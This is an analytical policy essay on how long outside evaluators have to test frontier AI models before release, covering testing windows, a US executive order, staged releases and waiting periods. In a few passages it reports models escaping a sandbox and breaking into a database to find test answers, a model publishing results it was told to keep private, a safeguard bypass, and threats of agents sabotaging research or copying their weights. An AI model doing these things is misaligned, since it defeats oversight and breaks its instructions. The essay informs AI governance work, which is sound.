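The main argument for a fixed minimum is that outside evaluators have little bargaining power. They can cite a published number in negotiations, and others can notice when a company allows less time. A fixed minimum would also help evaluators plan, because they could prepare a training run only if they knew in advance that they would have time to finish it.

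Companies object that longer tests delay launches and occupy staff. At the pace of Google's Gemini 4 launches, a 28-day test for each model would keep almost two models with outside testers at any time. The tests need not delay every launch if they start on near-final checkpoints and overlap with the company's own tests, but staff would still have to support them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the work and use standard terms to shorten negotiations. They also think deeper access can partly make up for a shorter window, since evaluators who see a model's output probabilities need fewer attempts to get a precise result. This would help with fixed sets of questions but would not shorten an RL run.

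The model may also change during the test. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the version tested over 20 business days may differ too much from the one the company releases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies also change the software around a model and users change how they use it. They recommend stating the conditions under which a finding holds, withdrawing it when those conditions change, and combining periodic in-depth assessments with continuous monitoring and reviews after major changes.

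For RL elicitation, testers could train a near-final checkpoint, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then run quick tests to check that the released version has similar starting abilities. These tests would not show whether the released version gains as much from training as the checkpoint did, so a large late change to the model would still require a new run. The risk of such a change is a reason to choose the checkpoint carefully, but it does not make a short testing window more useful, because a company can also change a model after a three-day test.

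The last objection is that one number cannot suit every method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says to use outside assessments "where appropriate" and in a form that fits the purpose. A set of multiple-choice questions may take an afternoon, so four weeks would add little. The Code already allows for this by making the period depend on the risk, the method and its novelty.

That flexibility has a drawback, because the company that wants to launch the model also judges what is adequate, and in most of the published cases evaluators got less than 20 business days. A better arrangement would make 20 business days the default and require a company to publish its reasons for giving less. Evaluators who have to build new training environments could also use the flexibility to ask for more than 20 business days, citing the novelty of their method.

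## The US executive order and its window of up to 30 days

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Under the order, AI companies may give the federal government access to certain new models for "up to 30 days" before other organisations receive them. This window is the nearest American equivalent to the EU's 20 business days, although it is a maximum and the EU's figure is a suggested minimum.

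### What the order asks for

The executive order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skill and to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

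Companies can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. The order also states that nothing in its section on this process authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models.

A company that gave the government three days would therefore be acting within the order. The order sets no deadline for the agencies to report their findings, and it doesn't require the company to wait for them. But the 30 days end when the model is released to partners. If partners then have it for some weeks before the public does, the agencies could use that time too, provided the company let them continue. They might also gain time at the start, because a company that asks early whether its model is covered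 may have to let them try a checkpoint.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order also doesn't mention open-weight models.

Companies face no penalty for not taking part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in their memo *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other companies' models as trusted partners. They advise developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

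### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a still earlier draft would have made the reviews mandatory.

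The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shorter access period the only substantive change between the two versions. A BGR director who used to work for Vice President Vance called the change a "minor win" for the technology industry and thought the rest of the order contained much that companies had complained about.

Some critics objected to government review itself. In May, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. It preferred policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's suggestion that companies share models with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a few weeks before release. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was mainly concerned about speed and wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To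 Washington*. The same article quotes a conservative advocacy group that called the vetting of models "welcome news".

None of these accounts connects 14, 30 or 90 days to how long a particular test takes. The difference is large for RL elicitation, as the earlier worked example shows. The table assumes that testers have training access from the first day.

| Plan | Time needed | 14 days (some in industry) | 30 days (signed order) | 90 days (May draft) |
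|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8.3-day run, prepared environments | 14 days | Borderline | Fits | Fits |
| Two 8.3-day runs, prepared environments | 23 days | Too short | Fits | Fits |
| One 19.6-day run, prepared environments | 26 days | Too short | Fits | Fits |
| Two 8.3-day runs, new environments | 31 days | Too short | Borderline | Fits |
| Two 19.6-day runs, prepared environments | 45 days | Too short | Too short | Fits |
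| Two 19.6-day runs, new environments | 53 days | Too short | Too short | Fits |

The cut to 30 days mostly affects tests on tasks that take an agent hours, because if the first run failed, there would be no time for a second. Long cyberattacks are such tasks, and the order is about cyberattacks. But a full 30 days would be longer than nearly all the published testing windows for closed models, so the bigger risk is that companies will offer much less than the maximum.

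### A framework that few people have read

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies that week, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

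In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. If the framework covers retraining a model, developers of open-weight models most need to know, and many of them probably haven't seen it.

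The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it again on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers. The White House does not seem to have published it since, so nobody outside the process can check whether it turns "up to 30 days" into a firmer promise, or whether companies are asked to provide any way to train their models.

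The benchmark will stay classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and concedes that this would take extra time and resources. If the checks had to fit into the same 30 days, they would leave less time for the tests.

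Six companies made their voluntary promise on outside auditors in a separate one-page accord, signed in September and summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones CNA lists do not include a testing period. An auditor who stays with a company between launches could have more time than an evaluator who arrives shortly before a launch, but that depends on contracts the companies have yet to announce.

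### Is the framework really voluntary?

Some observers doubt that companies can refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions amount to licensing and implicitly threaten other developers. The think tank opposes the administration on many subjects, but both events it cites are public.

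The legal basis for a formal licence would be weak. Just Security, a law and policy forum, points out that the government would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. Export controls rest on separate powers, so the administration can use them to pressure a company even though the order itself creates no duty.

This pressure could give testers more time, since a company that fears losing its launch has a reason to wait for the government's decision. But testers can't plan a training run around that extra time, because an official can start or end an informal delay suddenly.

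### What CAISI receives

The order doesn't name the agency that will do the testing. Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to have a meaningful role. By October, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* shows. The change followed an order from Trump to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government communications.

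CAISI was testing models well before June. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the new agreements and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

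Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. NIST's announcement does not mention fine-tuning or a minimum testing time, and nothing else public indicates that CAISI can train the models it receives. CAISI may have undisclosed arrangements, particularly since the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

If CAISI receives a version of the model without safeguards, it doesn't have to remove refusals itself. But testing that version as it is won't reveal hacking skills that the model would gain only through further training, and the order's benchmark is supposed to measure hacking.

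Classified testing could make it easier for evaluators to retrain a model. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers normally reveals the test questions to the developer. The alternative is to receive the model's weights, but this almost never happens, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which describes a pilot that kept an evaluator's questions hidden from Google. The government has a strong reason to keep its classified questions off company servers. If it therefore obtained a copy of a model to run on its own secure machines, its testers could also retrain that copy, provided that the company agreed and the machines were powerful enough. NIST did not say in its announcement whether any company has handed over a copy.

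CAISI's capacity also matters. Its forty evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026 average about two a month. If each had included two training runs in prepared environments, which take 23 days of work in the example, one or two evaluations would have been in progress at any time. That seems manageable for a well-staffed agency with enough GPUs. But *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls the American centre a "bit player" and describes its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful.

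### Who tests first

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic received a request to let US agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. The effect on the UK institute depends on whether the US agencies must finish first or only start first. Suppose a company has a near-final checkpoint ready 30 days before launch. If both governments start on the first day, each has 30 days. If the UK institute has to wait until the US agencies finish, and they take 20 days, it has 10 left, which is less than the 14 days needed for even one successful training run in the example. If the US agencies only get a week's head start, the UK institute has 23 days, just enough for two runs.

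Testing one after the other has some advantages. The company has to support only one group at a time and could give that group all the computing power it has set aside for outside training runs. The second group may also get a version closer to the final one. But the UK institute already has little time to spare, and a delay in the American tests would shorten its window further unless the company postponed the launch.

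The executive order could have a similar effect without any special request. It places the government's access before the release to "other trusted partners" but doesn't define them. If the UK institute or a private evaluator such as METR counts as one, it would get access only after the government. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

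### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, the best-known state law on advanced AI, doesn't set a minimum testing time. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Developers must publish a report before deploying a model. Large developers must state in it how far outside evaluators were involved, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes. A company could probably meet that requirement without revealing how many days the evaluators had.

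An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, went further. It would have imposed safety duties starting before training and required annual independent audits. Its successor, SB 53, also dropped a requirement to disclose testing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 because it cannot stop a deployment, so a company may launch a model before finishing its tests.

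New York's RAISE Act does not appear to set a testing time either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with SB 53 and an Illinois bill as measures based on published safety frameworks. The proposed federal Great American AI Act closely follows the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that, under the Act, a company could publish its report on the same day it releases the model.

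California may soon require more. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had already signed laws on independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. The article's summary of the recommendations doesn't give a number of days, but testing during development would let evaluators start training runs long before launch.

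The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require companies to submit covered models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. The review would cover hacking and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying their models. The full 60 days would be enough for every plan in the table above.

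The 30 days in this bill are a deadline for the government and do not guarantee testers a minimum amount of time. If the NSA doesn't finish in time, the company may release its model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests, arguing that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. If a training run failed on day 25, the NSA would need the extension or have to judge the model without a result.

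## Staged release: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and open weights

A fixed testing period gives evaluators more time, but it can keep a model off the market while they work. In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first, then decides before each expansion whether to continue. Long tests could run during the early stages, while the first customers pay for the model and report its faults. OpenAI set the precedent with GPT-2, which it published in four steps between February and November 2019 because it feared misuse. At each step it released a larger version, so a test of one version did not cover the next.

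### What staging needs in order to work

Suppose a company opens a finished model to 50 customers and to its outside testers on the same day. In the earlier worked example, testers with prepared environments need about 23 days for two training runs. If the company takes another week to study the result, it can open the model to everyone on day 30. Without the limited stage, it would either earn nothing from the model for a month or launch before it had the result.

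This works only if the weights stay fixed. If the company improves the model during the limited stage and launches the new version, the testers have measured a model that the public never gets. Testers can still fine-tune the model, because they train a copy while customers use the original. The company can also keep changing the filters around the model, which block dangerous requests and answers but do not affect what the model can learn from fine-tuning.

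The testers must also be allowed to fine-tune the model. Customers in a limited release normally only send it requests, and months of such use would not show what the model could learn from further training.

The limited stage has to be long enough to cover any wait for training access, the test itself and the company's decision. The wider release also has to depend on the result, because a test that cannot change the launch date only documents the risk. The company should decide beforehand which results would delay or stop the release.

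Three developers staged the release of a leading model in 2026, in each case largely because of its hacking skills.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the limited stage | 7 April | 26 June | 28 October |
| General release | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | 9 July | 10 November |
| Length of the limited stage | 63 days | 13 days | 13 days |
| Same weights in both stages | No | Not stated | Not stated |
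| Fine-tuning by outside testers | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| What the general release waited for | New safeguards | Government approval | Better safeguards; government testing was under way |

### Claude Mythos Preview: enough time, but a different model at the end

Anthropic at first restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview without presenting this as a step towards general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it published a 244-page safety report on the model but announced no plans to sell it commercially. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary because the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web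 browser.

The first group had about 50 members. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and gives prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the limited stage may have earned it little at first.

The partners mostly tested their own software rather than the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. This work showed that finding flaws had become easier than checking and repairing them, but it could not show how much training would improve the model's hacking. Anthropic does not seem to have published any test in which outsiders fine-tuned Mythos Preview. In its June update, it listed safety testers among the groups it would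 prioritise in later expansions.

In the same update, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It said that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Presumably the new safeguards were nearly finished when Anthropic wrote its update.

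The 63 days between first access and the launch of Fable 5 would have been enough for every training plan discussed so far, including two long runs in new environments, which take about 53 days. But the weights changed during that time. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, as updates of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported gains in cybersecurity and biology. A training test that ended in May would therefore have measured a weaker model than the one Anthropic launched in June.

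Such gains can be large. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. This 14.6-point gain happens to equal the improvement that Mehta and colleagues got from their whole training run on programming tasks. The two tests are not comparable in difficulty, but a single update could eliminate a safety margin based on an earlier version.

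Anthropic based its decision to go ahead with the release on safeguards rather than on how much the model could learn through fine-tuning. This is defensible for a closed model, but it means that a fine-tuning test would probably not have changed the release date.

An outside test did affect the models' availability after launch. On 12 June, three days after the launch, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend both new models over a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the technique was, because researchers could get the same behavior from other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Techopedia reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had retrained the filter and CAISI had confirmed that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of attempts.

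Anthropic and CAISI needed only 19 days for the repair, the check and the negotiations, because a filter is a separate program that a company can retrain and test quickly. The check was also narrow. If each attempt still had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, unless Anthropic closed the account first. Still, the episode shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model within days and bring it back after a test.

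Anthropic has since turned the two stages into two permanent levels of access. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. A training test of those weights would cover both versions, but if Anthropic launches both at about the same time, there is no time between the two releases to run it.

### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon: thirteen days each

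OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 with about 20 companies on 26 June, which some accounts wrongly treat as the date the government cleared the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies taking part. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" their participation with the government, which had asked for the preview. OpenAI planned to continue testing in the meantime and expected a general release within weeks.

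The US government cleared GPT-5.6 for release on 7 or 8 July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House had agreed after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. According to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, the Commerce Department approved the release after further government tests. OpenAI immediately began extending the preview to other countries and launched all three versions on 9 July, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* had announced.

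GPT-5.6 comes closest of the three cases to a launch that depended on a test. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive not to release the model publicly without approval, so the government could probably have delayed it further. But the government has not published its tests or the result that would have led it to refuse approval, so outsiders can't tell whether the release depended on the tests or on the talks.

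Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October it gave the model to selected cybersecurity companies, with more partners to follow through its Fairwind Program, which gives defenders early access. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* says Google restricted access to allow testing before the release. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) quotes Google as saying it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary testing process. Google also wanted to improve the model's safeguards before it gave developers access.

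On the first day of the limited stage, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised wider availability "soon", according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Google does not appear to have published what the government's testers found, or whether an alarming result would have delayed the wider release.

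Thirteen days is one day less than the example's shortest plan, which assumes prepared environments and a single successful run of 8.3 days. Testers with a shorter run could have finished, but only if they had training access from the start. Carbon would have been especially hard to train on the tasks it was built for, since Google reports that it can work on an engineering problem for days. If each attempt took one day, and the training software waited for every attempt to finish before adjusting the weights, 13 days would allow at most 13 steps, compared with the 108 that Mehta and colleagues used. Testers would have had to choose much shorter tasks and argue that the results carried over to long ones.

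A longer first stage might have hurt Google less than its pace of launches suggests. If Google had kept Carbon in the limited stage for 30 days, it would have opened the model to everyone on 27 November, 17 days later than it did. In the meantime, most customers could have used Gemini 4 Argon, the earlier and less advanced model. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that Google considers Argon the better choice for ordinary tasks and even for most software engineering. The delay would mainly have affected scientists and developers with unusually hard problems, and Google could have given some of them early access.

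### Do early partners gain an unfair advantage?

Companies left out of a limited release can reasonably complain that their rivals get the best model first. Project Glasswing's launch partners include some of the richest companies in the world. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* how the government had a say in which customers got GPT-5.6 first. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users and should not become the long-term default.

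Whether the advantage is unfair depends mostly on what the partners may do with the model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises defenders a "critical head start" over attackers. NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the scheme had more than 650 partners at its launch in September and that only their internal security teams could use the models. A bank that finds holes in its own software under such rules mainly protects its customers. It gains much less over its competitors than if it could also use the model to build products.

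For its second group of partners, Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many people depend on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours large organisations, but outsiders can examine the reason for it. It also brought in hospitals, water suppliers and power companies, which the first group had largely lacked.

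The complaint is harder to answer for GPT-5.6, because it is a general-purpose model, its preview had only about 20 customers, and neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have published the criteria for choosing them. A longer stage would make the problem worse, since a month's lead in software development is worth more than a 13-day lead. Developers who want time for long tests should therefore publish their criteria and limit what early customers may do with the model. If they can't enforce such limits, they could give the model only to testers and forgo the revenue. That would be fairer to customers, but it would remove the main commercial reason to prefer staging to a plain delay.

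### Open weights: hosted access first

A developer cannot take back published weights, so it needs the result of the long test before it publishes them.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model only through its own servers. Testers would fine-tune those exact weights, and the developer would publish them only if the fine-tuned copy stayed below a limit set in advance. To prove that it had not changed the weights in between, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the file on the first day. This short code is computed from the file's contents, so anyone who later downloaded the weights could check that they match.

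The hosted stage could be profitable, because the developer is the only seller until the weights are public and other companies can run the same model and undercut its price. A developer that already sells fine-tuning, such as Thinking Machines, has most of the software that outside testers would need. The plan suits small laboratories and universities less well, because they may lack the servers to host a large model for the public.

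Few real examples exist, and none meets all the conditions. Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small for testing, but for no more than 16 days after it launched the larger Inkling. That would have been long enough for one successful training run in prepared environments, but not for two.

xAI waited longer with Grok-1, its first model. It offered a chatbot based on Grok-1 from November 2023 and published weights in March 2024, but it did not present the four months as a testing period. The weights it published were also those of the base model, from before xAI had trained it to hold conversations. Experience with the chatbot was therefore only indirect evidence about the file that people could download.

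A hosted stage that passes without incident should not reassure a developer much, because filters and account bans are still in place and ordinary customers have little reason to train the model in dangerous skills. The hosted stage helps safety mainly by giving testers time to do that training.

### What tests after an open-weight release can achieve

Outside evaluators have mostly tested Chinese open-weight models after their release. CAISI has examined models from DeepSeek, and METR has measured how well models from DeepSeek and Alibaba work as agents. Evaluators have freedom in these tests that METR did not have with GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't need the developer's permission or have to meet a launch date. They can keep their test questions secret by running the model on their own machines, and they can publish their findings without the developer's approval.

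These are also the best conditions for RL elicitation. An evaluator could spend 53 days on two long runs, inspect the model's internals and start again if the scoring program was faulty. The main limit is hardware. Mehta and colleagues used 64 GPUs, which a government agency can afford more easily than a small nonprofit can. So far, neither CAISI nor METR seems to have published results from a long training run of this kind on a Chinese model.

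A test after release can still help people defend themselves. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI studied GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fixed code can become public before users receive the update. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by shipping updates sooner after they publish the code, even if the model stays available.

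Such results can also lead cloud companies to stop hosting a model, or lead its developer to be more careful with the next one. If evaluators published how much each model gained from training, testers of closed models could use the figures to choose their safety margins.

But if a test after release takes 28 days, attackers will have had the model for 28 days by the time it ends, and they keep their copies whatever the result. A developer that relies on outsiders to test its model after release has in effect already decided that the risk is acceptable.

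### What a 28-day hold would cost

Open-weight developers have a commercial reason not to wait, because their models are already behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months, based on scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A 28-day hold is nearly a third of that. Other estimates vary a good deal depending on the tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis scores, and *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

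| Estimate | Gap | 28 days as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months | 31% |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, for GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 27% |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 23% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | 15 to 23% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 9 to 12% |

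The larger gap on private benchmarks may mean that some open models score higher on public ones partly because they saw similar questions in training. If so, a month's hold uses up a smaller share of the lead over open models than Raschka's figure implies.

The comparison with closed models also leaves out rival open models, which matter most to a single developer. People often choose an open model because it is cheap, and it will still be cheap a month later. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, stresses how much users save once an open model can do a task that previously required a closed one. It also describes competition among open models as brutal, with users concentrated on only a few. A developer that waits while its open-weight rivals do not could lose its place among those few. If they all waited, none would be at a disadvantage, but no authority could impose a hold on both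 Chinese and American companies.

If the developer offered hosted access during the hold, only customers who needed the weights would have to wait. The developer could also shorten the hold by starting the test on a near-final checkpoint, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The safety benefit of waiting depends on what else people can download, as OpenAI found when rival models came out during its gpt-oss tests. If a rival publishes an equally capable model on day 10 of a hold, the remaining 18 days protect few people. A hold therefore makes most sense for a model clearly more capable than any available open-weight model, though that is also when the developer has the most to gain from publishing first.

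## Testing before the launch: waiting periods and periodic reviews

Fixed testing periods and staged releases give testers time before most outsiders receive a model, but the developer's own staff often have it much earlier. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* discusses a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. The chart places an early version of Claude Mythos in late February 2026, about six weeks before the first Project Glasswing partners got access and more than three months before the public got Fable 5. Tests that finish just before a launch come too late to prevent problems in the months leading up to it.

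### Harm before the launch

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, so testing them before sale makes sense. A powerful model can harm people who never use it. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and an employee can misuse the model in secret. A model used as an agent inside the company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. METR thought some of these risks could arise even during training. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also argued in 2026 that harm can arise during training or internal tests.

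METR still thought that tests before release were probably necessary. But it also wanted companies to test for dangerous skills earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents of this kind. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking test. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, where they could find the answers to the test. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

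One of the main reasons to run a fine-tuning test on a closed model is that its weights could be stolen. This could happen as soon as the first capable checkpoint exists, so the result is useful long before launch. But the test also creates a new danger. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a capability test, and a copy deliberately trained to hack would need at least as much containment as the model in that test. Testers would also have to guard the copy's weights or delete them afterwards.

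Stricter containment can make fine-tuning for safety tests harder to set up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access as the responsible approach. OpenAI had earlier trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with a web browser. If the offline approach covers elicitation, testers repeating the gpt-oss run would first have to prepare a stored collection of web pages.

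### What each waiting period blocks

One response is to keep a new model out of the company's own research for a while. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a rule on 30 November 2026. He had already argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a complete pause and proposes, among other things, a speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement.

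After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on upcoming models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, adds that alignment, security and safety work are exempt from this rule. As described, the rule doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model during those 14 days or using it for other internal work, such as writing code for its products.

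Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It separately postponed the full internal deployment of one model. Neither decision follows from the 14-day rule.

Amodei suggests that legislation set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which summarises the proposal, lists the power to block a launch under a different principle, which would let regulators stop a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

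*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposed that a company file a checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an auditor and then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a waiting period ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

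| Rule | When the wait starts | What the company may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | When training ends | Use the model in research on upcoming models | Safety work, other internal work, public release |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | When training ends | Use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models | Safety work; public release, unless a regulator blocks it |
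| Anna Wang's 10 days, rising to as many as 90 | When the company files the fingerprint | Use the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing | Continue training the checkpoint |

Anna Wang doesn't mention public release in her main rule, but a company would be unlikely to launch a model that its own engineers may not use yet. She also notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has briefly discussed a much longer wait, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

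Amodei's November essay describes a different kind of measure, a six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of training, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific incident led to the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

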